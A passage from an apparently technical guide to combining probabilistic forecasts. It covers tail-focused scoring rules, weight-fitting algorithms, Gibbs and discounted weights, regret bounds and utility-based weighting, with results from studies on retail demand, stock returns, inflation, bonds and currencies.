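Higher scores are better. Let $R$ be demand of 120 or more, and suppose demand turns out to be 95. Model A gave demand below 120 a probability of 0.977, so it scores $\log0.977=-0.02$. Model B gave it 0.691 and scores $\log0.691=-0.37$. These scores would be the same for any other demand below 120. If demand is 130 instead, each model's score is the log of its density there, which is $\log0.00044=-7.72$ for A and $\log0.0121=-4.41$ for B. Model A therefore scores 0.35 higher than model B in each week with demand below 120, but 3.31 lower in the week with demand of 130.

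The censored score remains proper because it is the ordinary log score for someone who sees the exact outcome inside the region but otherwise learns only that it fell outside. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, split it into two parts. Inside the region, $\log p(y)$ equals $\log\big(p(y)/P(R)\big)+\log P(R)$. The first term scores the shape of the forecast within the region. The second, together with $\log(1-P(R))$ for outcomes outside, is a log score for whether the outcome will fall in the region. Scoring only busy weeks leaves out $\log(1-P(R))$, the penalty for predicting too many busy weeks.

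Gneiting and Ranjan proposed two weighted versions of the CRPS in a separate 2011 paper. The threshold-weighted version applies a non-negative weight $u(z)$ to each threshold $z$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_u(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}u(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz.$$

The quantile-weighted version applies a weight $v(\alpha)$ to each quantile level, using the pinball loss $\rho_\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_v(F,y)=2\int_0^1 v(\alpha)\,\rho_\alpha\big(F^{-1}(\alpha),y\big)\,d\alpha.$$

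Both scores are proper because the weight depends on the threshold or quantile level, not on the outcome, so every week counts, including the quiet ones. The quantile-weighted score also relates directly to decisions, since $v$ sets the weight given to the newsvendor with each critical ratio. If $v$ is concentrated very close to 0.95, minimising this score is nearly the same as minimising the cost to a shop with a critical ratio of 0.95.

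These scores rank the extremist forecast last again. For outcomes above 1.64, Lerch and colleagues report censored penalties of 0.164 for the perfect forecast, 0.204 for the unconditional one and 2.205 for the extremist. The corresponding threshold-weighted CRPS values are 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575, so this score barely separates the first two forecasts. The same weakness appears with the real returns discussed below.

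Lerch and colleagues doubt that focused scores help much in comparing forecasts. In their simulations, standard tests for a difference in average score were often better at detecting the superior forecast with the plain log score than with a focused one. Part of the reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that if one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares their log scores over all outcomes. Holzmann and Klar reply that the simulations leave out the case focused scores are meant for, where a forecast is good inside the region that matters and poor outside it. Someone who cares only about that region should want this forecast, but the plain log score may reject it. Holzmann and Klar's argument is more relevant to choosing weights, because focused weights can differ from ordinary ones in the long run only when every pool is wrong somewhere.

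### Fitting the weights

To fit a linear pool to the censored score, the forecaster first reduces each model's forecast in each period to one number, $c_{j,t}$. This is the density that model $j$ gave to the outcome if the outcome fell in the region, and the probability it gave to the outside if not. Both combine linearly in a pool, so the best weights solve

$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\Big(\sum_j w_j\,c_{j,t}\Big).$$

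This has the same form as the problem for optimal log-score weights, so the same algorithms work. One of them starts from equal weights and repeatedly applies

$$w_j\ \leftarrow\ w_j\times\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_{j,t}}{\sum_k w_k\,c_{k,t}}.$$

A model gains weight if its numbers are, on average, larger relative to the pool's. The weights stay non-negative and sum to one at every step, and the score never falls.

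The CRPS leads to an even simpler problem. Because the weights sum to one, the pool's error at any threshold is the weighted average of the models' errors:

$$\sum_j w_jF_{j,t}(z)-\mathbf 1\{y_t\le z\}=\sum_j w_j\big(F_{j,t}(z)-\mathbf 1\{y_t\le z\}\big).$$

Squaring this, multiplying by $u(z)$, integrating over $z$ and averaging over time gives $\sum_j\sum_k w_jw_kA_{jk}$, where

$$A_{jk}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\int u(z)\big(F_{j,t}(z)-\mathbf 1\{y_t\le z\}\big)\big(F_{k,t}(z)-\mathbf 1\{y_t\le z\}\big)dz.$$

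The average score is therefore a quadratic function of the weights. It is also convex, since it is an average of squares, so standard software finds the minimum without any risk of stopping at a merely local one. For two models, the weight on the first is

$$w_1=\frac{A_{22}-A_{12}}{A_{11}+A_{22}-2A_{12}},$$

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. This is Bates and Granger's formula for correlated errors, with $A$ in place of the covariance matrix. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, prove that the problem is quadratic for a whole family of scores that includes the CRPS and its usual weighted versions.

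With a very long record, the shop would get these results:

| Score used for the weights | Weight on A | Pool's chance of demand of at least 120 | Order at a critical ratio of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, all weeks | 0.24 | 24% | 140 |
| Log score, busy weeks only | 0.00 | 31% | 143 |
| Censored score, demand of at least 120 | 0.53 | 16% | 135 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, demand of at least 120 | 0.56 | 15% | 134 |
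| Censored score, demand of at most 80 | 0.00 | 31% | 143 |
| *True distribution* | – | 16% | 133 |

Focusing the log score on high demand reduces the extra cost, relative to the ideal order, from about 5% to about 0.5%. But the weights depend heavily on the region chosen, and a manager who worries about slumps would give model A no weight. The true chance of demand below 80 is 16%, but it is 7% under model B and 2% under model A, so adding any of model A makes the pool worse in that region.

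A forecaster who cares about several regions of the distribution could also let the weights vary between them. Allen and colleagues tried this on operational wind-speed forecasts, and their pool was 10–18% more accurate than a linear pool with optimised weights and 20–30% more accurate than one with equal weights. These gains come from the pool's greater flexibility, not from emphasising a tail.

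### Tail-focused pools for stock returns

The main test on financial data comes from Opschoor, van Dijk and van der Wel, in *Combining density forecasts using focused scoring rules* (2017). They start with an invented example in which the true distribution has a standard deviation of 2 below zero and 1 above it, and the two models to combine are N(0, 2²) and N(0, 1²). The log score gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but a censored score for the lowest 15% of outcomes gives all the weight to the wider model. The wider model still understates the probability of that region, at about 11% instead of 15%, but the narrower model puts it below 1%.

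They then combined 18 models of daily returns on four stock indexes, the S&P 500, the Dow Jones, the FTSE and the Nikkei, from January 2000 to June 2013. The models differ in how they track volatility and in the shape they assume for the distribution of returns. Each day, they estimated the models on the latest 750 returns and chose the weights that would have scored best over the latest 750 forecasts. These two windows left between 1,766 and 1,882 days per index for testing. The region of interest was the lowest 15% or 25% of returns, so only about 112 or 187 of the 750 days used to choose the weights fell in it.

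They compared the pools with a model confidence set, the group of methods that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the best one. Four indexes and two regions gave eight comparisons on the censored score. The pools with censored-score weights were in the set all eight times, the pools with log-score weights and those with threshold-weighted CRPS weights four times each, and the equally weighted pools once. The gains on the S&P 500 came mainly at the start and end of the global financial crisis. Focusing on the tail did no detectable harm elsewhere, since the censored-score pools also stayed in the set when the test used the log score for the whole distribution.

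However, a much simpler scheme was also in the set all eight times. It weights each model by the exponential of its past log score and does not target the tail. When Opschoor and colleagues compared the methods by the threshold-weighted CRPS, they could not distinguish between any of them.

They also looked at one-day 99% Value-at-Risk, a standard measure of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. The table shows how often actual losses exceeded it, with the tail set to the lowest 15% for the first two methods. The last column lists the indexes for which a method failed at least one of two tests at the 5% level. The first tests whether losses above Value-at-Risk occur with the right frequency and do not cluster, and the second tests whether past information predicts them.

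| Weights | S&P 500 | Dow Jones | FTSE | Nikkei | Failed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored score | 1.34% | 1.18% | 1.49% | 0.96% | none |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.67% | 1.50% | 1.22% | 0.62% | S&P 500, Nikkei |
| Log score | 1.67% | 1.34% | 1.06% | 1.08% | S&P 500, Dow Jones |
| Equal | 1.13% | 0.81% | 1.28% | 0.62% | Nikkei |

Opschoor and colleagues conclude that the censored-score estimates are superior, but the advantage over equal weights is small. Both methods miss the 1% target by about a quarter of a percentage point on average, and equal weights fail the tests for only one index. No method was significantly better than any other on the pinball loss at the 1% level. Opschoor and colleagues advise caution with this loss because it penalises excess losses more heavily, and they argue that it would favour a method that produced no excess losses. That objection seems wrong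 on average, because the true quantile has the lowest expected pinball loss and an overly cautious forecast increases the pinball loss on every day without an excess loss. The lack of significant differences may be better explained by the small amount of data, since only about 19 excess losses were expected per index.

### A distribution over the weights

The methods so far produce a single best set of weights. Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2020), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, instead keep a probability distribution over all possible weights and update it with the chosen score. Starting from a prior $\pi(w)$, the updated distribution is

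$$\pi(w\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\ \propto\ \pi(w)\,\exp\Big(\tau\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(p_{w,t},y_t)\Big),$$

where $p_{w,t}$ is the pool with weights $w$, a higher score is better and $\tau$ sets how strongly the scores count against the prior. With the log score and $\tau=1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating of the pool's weights. Unlike Bayesian model averaging, it does not need any model or pool to be true.

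Loaiza-Maya and colleagues also use $\tau=1$ for the censored score, because it is the log score of a censored outcome. The CRPS cannot be read as the log score of an outcome and is in the outcome's units, so they choose $\tau$ to make the updating about as fast as it would be with the log score. They prove that, as the record grows, the distribution concentrates on the weights with the best expected score and the forecasts converge to those from direct optimisation, whatever positive value $\tau$ converges to. In practice, the method differs from direct optimisation in shorter records, because it averages over all plausible weights. For a linear pool of fixed forecasts, that average is the pool with the mean weights.

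The same update works for the parameters of a single model. In a small experiment of this kind, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues simulated skewed returns with changing volatility and forecast them with a simple model that assumes normal errors. The table gives average scores over 2,000 forecasts, where higher is better, and shows both the benefit and the drawback of focusing on part of the distribution.

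| Score used for updating | Log score | Censored score, lowest 10% | Censored score, highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (ordinary Bayes) | −1.361 | −0.409 | −0.275 |
| Censored, lowest 10% | −1.442 | −0.394 | −0.383 |
| Censored, highest 10% | −3.007 | −1.416 | −0.240 |

Each update performs best on the score it uses. But the update that targets high returns improves the score for those returns by only 0.035 and worsens the score for the lower tail by about 1.0, so its forecasts would be dangerous for anyone who also cares about losses. In the wider simulations, which include a pool of two models with an unknown weight, updating with a given score almost always gave the best results on that score.

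### When a focused pool loses on its own score

Martin and colleagues found less favourable results. They argue that focusing works only if the forecasting model is "compatible" with the process that generated the data, meaning flexible enough for the score to reward what it is meant to reward. If the model is compatible, focusing helps more when the model is more misspecified.

They first tested this on a single model with normal errors, using simulated returns with much heavier tails. When fitted by the log score, the model had a censored score of −0.568 on the lowest 10% of returns. Fitting it to that region instead improved the score to −0.520. The improvement shrank to 0.001 when the simulated tails were close to normal. They then returned to the heavy tails but fixed the model's mean at zero. The version fitted to the lowest 10% now scored −0.565, and a version fitted to the *highest*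 10% did slightly better, at −0.564. When the mean is free, fitting can shift the whole distribution towards the losses and so match them better. Fixing the mean prevents this shift, so every score leads to nearly the same forecast.

For pools, Martin and colleagues simulated a series with five kinds of random error and combined three simple models. They chose both the models' parameters and the weights by the same score. In four of the five cases, where the errors were normal or symmetric with heavier tails, the pool fitted to the log score was the best on every score, including the tail scores. They attribute this to the pool's flexibility and to the log score's more efficient use of data. Each set of weights was based on only 50 forecasts, and about five of the outcomes would fall in a 10% tail.

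Focusing did help in the fifth case, where the errors were strongly skewed and none of the models allowed for skewness. For the highest 10% of outcomes, the focused pool scored −0.191 and the log-score pool −0.207. For the lowest 10%, the pool fitted to the lowest 20% scored best, at −0.297, compared with −0.300 for the pool fitted to the lowest 10%. Fitting the weights to a somewhat wider region than the one of interest may therefore work better when data are scarce.

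The evidence for focusing was stronger with real returns. Martin and colleagues combined three models for the S&P 500 and for an index of emerging markets, and tested the pools on more than 3,500 days between March 2006 and May 2020. On the S&P 500, the pool fitted to the lowest 10% of returns had a better censored score for those returns (−0.348) than the log-score pool (−0.366). Focusing typically improved the pools less than it improved the single models.

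The same experiment shows that weights fitted to emphasize one region of the distribution do not necessarily suit the decision at hand. Martin and colleagues also measured the pinball loss at the 5% level, which is the relevant loss for setting a 95% Value-at-Risk.

| Score used for the pool | Pinball loss at 5%, S&P 500 | Pinball loss at 5%, emerging markets |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.159 | 0.149 |
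| Censored score, lowest 10% | 0.266 | 0.277 |
| Pinball loss at 5% | 0.134 | 0.127 |

The pool that focused on the lower tail had a pinball loss 67% higher than the log-score pool on the S&P 500 and 86% higher on emerging markets. Fitting the weights to the pinball loss itself reduced that loss by about 15% on both. A likely reason the tail-focused pool did worse is that its region has a fixed boundary while volatility changes. On a calm day, the 5% quantile of returns can lie above the boundary, where the censored score does not depend on the shape of the forecast. A forecaster who needs a particular quantile should therefore set the boundary high enough to include that quantile even on calm days, or fit the weights to the pinball loss.

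## How can past gains and losses set the weights?

Fitting weights to a pinball loss or a tail score means searching for the pool that would have done best over the whole record. A simpler method scores each model separately. Each week the manager works out what an order based on each model would have earned, and then moves weight towards the models that would have earned more. (This requires knowing demand in full. A shop that sold out may not know how many sales it missed.)

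### Updating the weights each period

Let $s_{t,j}$ be the score of model $j$ in period $t$, where higher is better. It can be a profit, a utility or a cost with a minus sign. The new weights are

$$w_{t,j}\ \propto\ (w_{t-1,j})^{\gamma}\,\exp(\tau\,s_{t-1,j}),$$

scaled to sum to one. Statisticians call these Gibbs weights. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how long old scores continue to matter. The learning rate $\tau$, a positive number, sets how strongly each score moves the weights.

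Suppose two models start with a weight of 0.5 each, and the manager measures profit in hundreds of pounds, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.5$. In week 1, an order based on model 1 would have earned £300 and one based on model 2 £100. The starting weights are equal, so only the exponentials matter. They are $e^{1.5}=4.48$ and $e^{0.5}=1.65$, which gives model 1 a weight of $4.48/6.13=0.73$. In week 2, the profits would have been £250 and £150. The unnormalised weights are $0.731^{0.9}\times e^{1.25}=2.63$ for model 1 and $0.269^{0.9}\times e^{0.75}=0.65$ for model 2, so model 1's weight rises to 0.80. In week 3, model 1 would have earned £50 and model 2 £350, so model 1's weight falls to 0.44.

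| | After week 1 | After week 2 | After week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit that week, model 1 | £300 | £250 | £50 |
| Profit that week, model 2 | £100 | £150 | £350 |
| **Weight on model 1** | | | |
| $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| $\gamma=1$, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| $\gamma=0.5$, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=2$ | 0.98 | >0.99 | 0.28 |
| $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.05$ | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

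Both models would have earned £600 in total. Without discounting, the weights therefore return to one half. With discounting, model 2 is ahead because its good week is the latest one. Repeating the update shows why:

$$w_{t,j}\ \propto\ (w_{1,j})^{\gamma^{t-1}}\exp\Big(\tau\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\gamma^{\,i-1}s_{t-i,j}\Big).$$

A score eleven periods older than the latest counts 31% as much if $\gamma=0.9$, but only 2% as much if $\gamma=0.7$. The learning rate $\tau$ multiplies the whole sum. The weights are nearly equal when $\tau$ is close to zero, and nearly all the weight goes to the model with the best discounted record when $\tau$ is very large. The right $\tau$ also depends on the units. A manager who measures profit in pounds instead of hundreds of pounds needs $\tau=0.005$ to get the same weights.

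Bayesian model averaging is a special case. If the score is the log score and both $\gamma$ and $\tau$ equal 1, then $\exp(\tau s_{t-1,j})$ is just the density that model $j$ gave to the latest outcome, and

$$w_{t,j}\ \propto\ w_{t-1,j}\;p_{j,t-1}(y_{t-1}).$$

Repeating this each period, starting from prior probabilities, produces the posterior model probabilities found in standard accounts such as *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2023). Keeping the log score and $\tau=1$ but lowering $\gamma$ gives dynamic model averaging, which Raftery, Kárný and Ettler proposed in 2010. In the earlier record, where model 1 led by an average of 0.2 per week, the BMA weights collapsed onto that model. Discounting prevents this. With $\gamma=0.9$, the log of the ratio $w_1/w_2$ would settle around $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$, giving model 1 a weight of about 0.88.

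Scoring the models one at a time is fast, but it doesn't account for how well they complement each other. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, point out that such schemes average the models that perform best individually, whereas optimising a pool means choosing the weights that make the combination perform best. The results can differ a lot. For the earlier shop with a critical ratio of 0.95, ordering from model B alone costs less than ordering from model A alone, so undiscounted Gibbs weighting would eventually put all the weight on B. The shop's costs would then be 9% higher than with the best pool, and also higher than with equal weights.

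### Gibbs weights as beliefs about the best model

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that using Bayes' rule with profits in place of probabilities is a valid way to update beliefs, provided the beliefs are about which option has the lowest expected loss and not which model is true. Their framework covers any unknown quantity that minimises an expected loss, which here is the identity of the best model.

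Let $\pi_j$ be the starting weight of model $j$ and $L_j$ its total loss so far, which is minus its total score. Bissiri and colleagues choose new weights that balance two aims, a low average loss and closeness to the starting weights:

$$\min_w\ \ \tau\sum_j w_jL_j+\sum_j w_j\log\frac{w_j}{\pi_j}.$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old weights. The two terms combine into

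$$\sum_j w_j\log\frac{w_j}{\pi_j\,e^{-\tau L_j}},$$

which is smallest when $w_j$ is proportional to $\pi_je^{-\tau L_j}$. This is the Gibbs update with $\gamma=1$.

Bissiri and colleagues choose the divergence based on a requirement they call coherence. Someone who processes the data week by week should end up with the same beliefs as someone who processes it all at once. They prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only Kullback–Leibler satisfies this.

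The coherence argument does not extend to discounting, because a discounted update depends on the order of the data. If model 1's bad week at the shop had come first instead of last, the model's final weight with $\gamma=0.9$ would have been 0.55 instead of 0.44. Someone who discounts assumes that the best model changes over time, while the coherence argument assumes a fixed target.

It also leaves the learning rate open. For the log score, $\tau=1$ is natural, but profits have no natural scale. Bissiri and colleagues discuss several ways to set it without endorsing one:

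- Match the expected loss from one observation to the expected loss implied by the prior. For squared error with a normal prior, this gives $\tau=1/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the data, and so recovers the usual Bayesian answer for normal data.
- Choose $\tau$ so that the resulting uncertainty intervals agree with conventional confidence intervals.
- Treat $\tau$ as another unknown with its own prior.
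- Decide how many observations the prior is worth, and scale the data to match.

The first method fails when the starting weights are equal, which is the most common case in forecast combination. The loss implied by the prior is then zero, so $\tau$ would be zero and the weights would never change. Bissiri and colleagues advise against using the method with a flat prior. They note that in practice people mostly choose the learning rate by judgement or by cross-validation, which means testing candidate values on data held back from the fitting.

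### A guarantee without probabilities

Computer scientists arrived at the same weights through a problem called prediction with expert advice, which needs no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Suppose that the loss $\ell_{t,j}$ of each of $J$ models always lies between 0 and $B$. Start from equal weights and use $\gamma=1$. Then, after $T$ periods,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\ell_{t,j}\;-\;\min_j\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,j}\ \le\ \frac{\log J}{\tau}+\frac{\tau B^2T}{8}.$$

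The left-hand side is the regret, the gap between the weighted average loss and the loss of the model that turned out best. The proof tracks $Z_t=\sum_j\exp(-\tau L_{t,j})$, where $L_{t,j}$ is model $j$'s total loss up to period $t$.

1. At the start $Z_0=J$. At the end, $Z_T$ is at least as large as the best model's term, so $\log(Z_T/Z_0)\ge-\tau\min_jL_{T,j}-\log J$.
2. In each period $Z_t/Z_{t-1}=\sum_jw_{t,j}\,e^{-\tau\ell_{t,j}}$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, says that the logarithm of this is at most $-\tau\sum_jw_{t,j}\ell_{t,j}+\tau^2B^2/8$.
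3. Adding up the second inequality over all periods and combining it with the first gives the bound.

The learning rate $\tau=\sqrt{8\log J/(B^2T)}$ minimizes the right-hand side, which becomes $B\sqrt{T\log J/2}$. This bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret goes to zero.

In the earlier delivery-van decision, the weekly cost is never more than £200. With two models and 100 weeks, the regret is at most $200\sqrt{100\times0.693/2}$, or about £1,180, which is £11.80 a week. Over 10,000 weeks, with $\tau$ chosen again for the longer period, it is at most £1.18 a week. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so going from two to fifteen only doubles it.

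The guarantee requires bounded losses because a single enormous loss could wipe out any earlier advantage. Demand and investment returns have no obvious upper limit, and neither does the penalty under the log score. But the log score has its own guarantee. With equal priors on the $J$ models, the density that BMA gives to the whole series is the average of the models' densities, so it is at least $1/J$ of the best one. BMA's total log score can therefore trail the best model's by at most $\log J$, or 2.7 for fifteen models, however long the series is.

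The bound compares the combination only with the best single model, so it allows the extra 9% that the shop with models A and B would pay. If every model is poor, the combination can satisfy the bound and still be poor. The bound no longer holds as stated when $\gamma<1$.

The bound applies to the weighted average of the models' losses, which may differ from the loss of an action chosen using the pooled forecast. Suppose model 1, with a weight of 0.7, puts the chance of a busy week at 10%, while model 2 puts it at 90%. The pooled chance is 34%, above the threshold of 30%, so the manager books the van for £60. If the week turns out quiet, the manager loses £60, while the weighted average loss is only $0.7\times0+0.3\times60=£18$. The manager could achieve the weighted average in expectation by following one model at random, with the weights as probabilities. Averaging the models' actions does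 at least as well if the loss is convex in the action.

### Rewarding forecasts at the right horizon

Because BMA rewards only one-step-ahead forecasts, it may not suit a central bank, which cares about inflation a year or two ahead when it sets interest rates. Lavine, Lindon and West (2020), in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, use Gibbs weights to reward the forecasts that matter. To target forecasts $k$ steps ahead, they score each model by

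$$\sum_{h=0}^{t-k}\gamma^{\,t-k-h}\log p_j(y_{h+k}\mid y_1,\dots,y_h),$$

which is the discounted sum of its log scores at that horizon.

They first tested the idea on 100 simulated periods. The outcome depended on two predictors, one with a quickly changing effect and one with a fairly steady effect. The four candidate models used each possible combination of these predictors. With weights based on forecasts 25 steps ahead, the top-weighted model always left out the unstable predictor. The top model under BMA nearly always included it, which is reasonable for forecasting the next period but harmful over 25. The horizon-based weights also gave smaller errors at every horizon from 1 to 25, which Lavine and colleagues did not find with real data.

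The real data were monthly US inflation, consumption and ten-year Treasury yields from 1991 to 2016, with forecasts evaluated over the last 252 months. The potential predictors included lags of 1 to 12 months of each series. Inflation has 39 possible predictors, which give about 550 billion possible models. Each month, the method therefore starts from the current best model, tries adding, removing or swapping one predictor, moves to one of the better variants and repeats.

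Lavine and colleagues aimed for accuracy exactly 24 months ahead and, as a separate goal, accuracy over the whole path of the next 24 months, which they scored by the joint density of all 24 values. Because the path score combines 24 monthly outcomes, they set $\tau=1/24$ to put it on the usual scale.

| Goal | Compared with BMA |
|---|---|
| 24 months ahead, three series | Better joint log density at 24 months, but less accurate at short horizons |
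| Whole 24-month path, three series | Similar at short horizons, with a growing advantage at longer ones |
| 24 months ahead, seven series | Larger differences, especially during economic upheaval, but again less accurate at short horizons |

The seven-series version added wages, money supply, corporate bonds and gold. For inflation, the 24-month weights favoured models with long lags, particularly of inflation and consumption a year earlier, while BMA favoured models with last month's inflation.

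The rival "BMA" used the same discount of 0.98, so the difference in results comes from the forecasts that each method rewards. But Lavine and colleagues plot the gains without giving an average, and they report no significance tests. Trading costs do not arise because nobody trades on the forecasts. A long horizon also delays learning, because the latest 24-month forecast that can be scored is already two years old. The method could therefore be slow to reduce the weight on a model that has stopped working. The framework allows any utility as the score, but these goals are still statistical. Later portfolio studies use the method as a comparison.

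### Weights for an investor in stocks

Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo (2015), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice under Decision-Based Model Combinations*, go further and let an investor's results affect the weights. Each month the investor puts a share $a$ of their wealth in the S&P 500 and the rest in Treasury bills, without borrowing or short selling. If $r$ is the bill rate and $y$ the return on stocks above it, one unit of wealth becomes

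$$W=(1-a)\,e^{r}+a\,e^{r+y},\qquad U(W)=\frac{W^{1-A}}{1-A}.$$

The number $A$ measures risk aversion and equals 5 in the main results. An investor with this utility would accept a sure loss of 2.4% to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%. The certainty equivalent of a risky return is the sure return that gives the same expected utility.

For each model, Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo find the share that maximises expected utility under its predictive distribution, and then calculate the certainty equivalent $f_{t,j}$ of the result. They average these values with a discount of $\gamma=0.95$:

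$$\zeta_{t,j}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{i\le t}\gamma^{\,t-i}f_{i,j}.$$

Changes in this average then move a hidden variable $z$ for each model, which determines its weight:

$$z_{t+1,j}=z_{t,j}+(\zeta_{t,j}-\zeta_{t-1,j})+\text{noise},\qquad w_{t+1,j}=\frac{\exp(z_{t+1,j})}{\sum_k\exp(z_{t+1,k})}.$$

Without the noise, the changes would add up to $\zeta_{t,j}$, apart from the starting values, and the weights would be Gibbs weights with a learning rate of $1-\gamma=0.05$. With the noise, a particle filter (a simulation method) estimates the weights, partly from how well each set of weights fits actual returns. The weights therefore depend on both economic and statistical performance.

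The combined forecast is a weighted average of one draw from each model's predictive distribution, plus a random error to allow for all the models being wrong, so it is not a linear pool either.

Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo used data from January 1927 to December 2010. They trained on the first 20 years and then forecast each of the 768 months from January 1947. They combined 15 models, each with one predictor, such as the dividend yield, inflation or the Treasury bill rate. In one version the models were linear regressions with fixed coefficients. In the other, both the coefficients and the volatility of returns could change over time.

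The comparison methods were equal weights, BMA, a linear pool with optimal log-score weights, and two schemes that help show where any gain comes from. One is the full scheme without the utility term, and the other is a linear pool that weights models in proportion to the latest change in $\zeta$. The table shows gains in annual certainty equivalent, in percentage points, over a forecast based on the historical mean return.

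| Combination | Fixed models | Time-varying models | Time-varying models, against a benchmark with changing volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.02 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| BMA | −0.05 | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Optimal log-score pool | −0.82 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Linear pool with utility-based weights | −0.03 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Full scheme without the utility term | −0.01 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Full scheme | 0.94 | 2.46 | 1.68 |

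The full scheme gains 0.92 points over equal weights when the models are fixed and 1.40 points when they vary over time. About half of the 1.40 points remains when the utility term is removed, so that half comes from other features of the scheme. The utility-based linear pool gains almost nothing over equal weights, but it is a weak test of the idea because its weights depend only on the latest change. The 2.46 gain falls to 1.68 when the benchmark also forecasts volatility, so part of that gain comes from forecasting volatility.

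The full scheme also produced more accurate forecasts. With fixed models, its squared errors were 2.3% lower than the benchmark's, compared with 0.5% for equal weights. With time-varying models, it improved the CRPS by 9.1%, compared with 7.7% for equal weights. It improved the log score by 11.7%, slightly less than the optimal log-score pool's 11.8%. Replacing the utility in the weights with each model's past log score raised the scheme's improvement to 12.3%, as one would expect if weights do best on the measure used to set them.

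The gains persisted under several changes. With time-varying models, the full scheme gained 2.33 points for a less cautious investor ($A=2$) and 1.26 for a more cautious one ($A=10$). It gained 3.25 points in 1947–1978 and 1.67 in 1979–2010. Changing the discount to 0.9 made little difference. With fixed models, the scheme's average gain for five industry portfolios from 1980 to 2010 was 2.1 points, compared with 0.4 for equal weights.

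These results still call for caution, partly because the wealth formula leaves out trading costs even though the investor may change the portfolio every month. The significance tests only compare forecast accuracy with that of the historical-mean benchmark. They do not cover the certainty-equivalent gains or the differences between combinations, so the 0.68 points that the utility term adds with time-varying models could partly be luck.

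The results are also hard to explain from the equations. For a single month, the certainty equivalent undoes the utility function, so $f_{t,j}$ equals the investor's realised wealth $W$. Risk aversion affects how much is invested under each model, but the score does not penalise risk any further. The score term is also tiny as the equations stand. If one model's portfolio returns 5 percentage points more than another's in a month, the ratio of their weights changes by about $0.05\times0.05$, or a quarter of one percent. The prior for the noise allows random monthly changes in $z$ with a standard deviation of around 0.5, which is 200 times as large. The equations include no rescaling of returns that would strengthen the score term, so it is hard to see how it could raise the gain from −0.01 to 0.94 with fixed models. When Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo assumed much less noise, so that the weights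 moved more smoothly, this gain fell to 0.27. The scale of the score is worth checking before using the scheme.

### Bonds and currencies

Caldeira, Moura and Santos (2018), in *Yield curve forecast combinations based on bond portfolio performance*, apply a more direct version of the idea to bonds. They start from dynamic model averaging, but make each model's weight depend on the returns of a bond portfolio based on its forecasts instead of the density it gave to the outcome. The portfolio balances expected return against variance. The nine models forecast the yield curve, which shows how interest rates vary with a bond's maturity. Each model pairs one of three standard descriptions of the curve with one of three assumptions about how its components move over time.

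Among 12 combination strategies, those based on returns clearly beat those based on statistical accuracy when judged by economic criteria such as the Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation). Strategies that used only the model with the highest return-based weight each period did even better. Gibbs weights approach this selection when the learning rate is very large. Caldeira and colleagues also varied the level of risk aversion and used a second dataset to check robustness. Their abstract describes the excess returns as net, which would normally mean after trading costs, but gives neither the size of the gains nor any significance test.

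If selecting one model works well, the choice of discount matters even more, because it determines how quickly the investor switches models. Lavine and colleagues see little benefit in considering several discounts, and cite earlier studies that support values between 0.95 and 1. Bernaciak and Griffin disagree, and propose learning the discount from the data. Their method first combines the models once for each of 12 discounts between 0.001 and 1. It then treats these combinations as models and weights them by their own discounted scores. When conditions change suddenly, the combinations with low discounts, which give less weight to old scores, score better and gain weight, so the effective discount falls.

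In a simulation with 20 forecasters and a true level that jumped repeatedly, the two-layer method had an average log score of −0.42, compared with −0.50 for the single-layer method and −4.34 for BMA, which settled on one wrong forecaster. Bernaciak and Griffin used the first 250 periods to choose the discount for the two-layer and single-layer methods.

They also built portfolios of major currencies using monthly data from November 1989 to July 2020. Each month they selected one of 32 models rather than averaging them, because averaging would have changed the portfolio's risk. The score was the portfolio's return divided by its standard deviation over the past twelve months, and they deducted trading costs of 0.08%. The two-layer version had a higher Sharpe ratio and more final wealth than the single-layer one. However, the wealth comparison uses the settings that scored best in hindsight,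 and they mention no significance test when discussing the portfolios.

Bernaciak and Griffin also report that a method's average score was much more closely related to its final Sharpe ratio when they used this return-based score than when they used the log score. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the return-based score is almost a monthly version of the Sharpe ratio, so the two should move together over the same period.

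Their last example shows where weighting by past performance can fail. They combined four models of quarterly US inflation, which at times all erred in the same direction. Weights that are non-negative and sum to one cannot correct such an error. The two-layer method did worse than a simple average of the two or three models with the best recent log scores, mainly because it sometimes put too much weight on one model just before that model forecast badly. The best method in that comparison could produce forecasts outside the range of the four models' forecasts.

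## How can weights take account of a decision not yet made?

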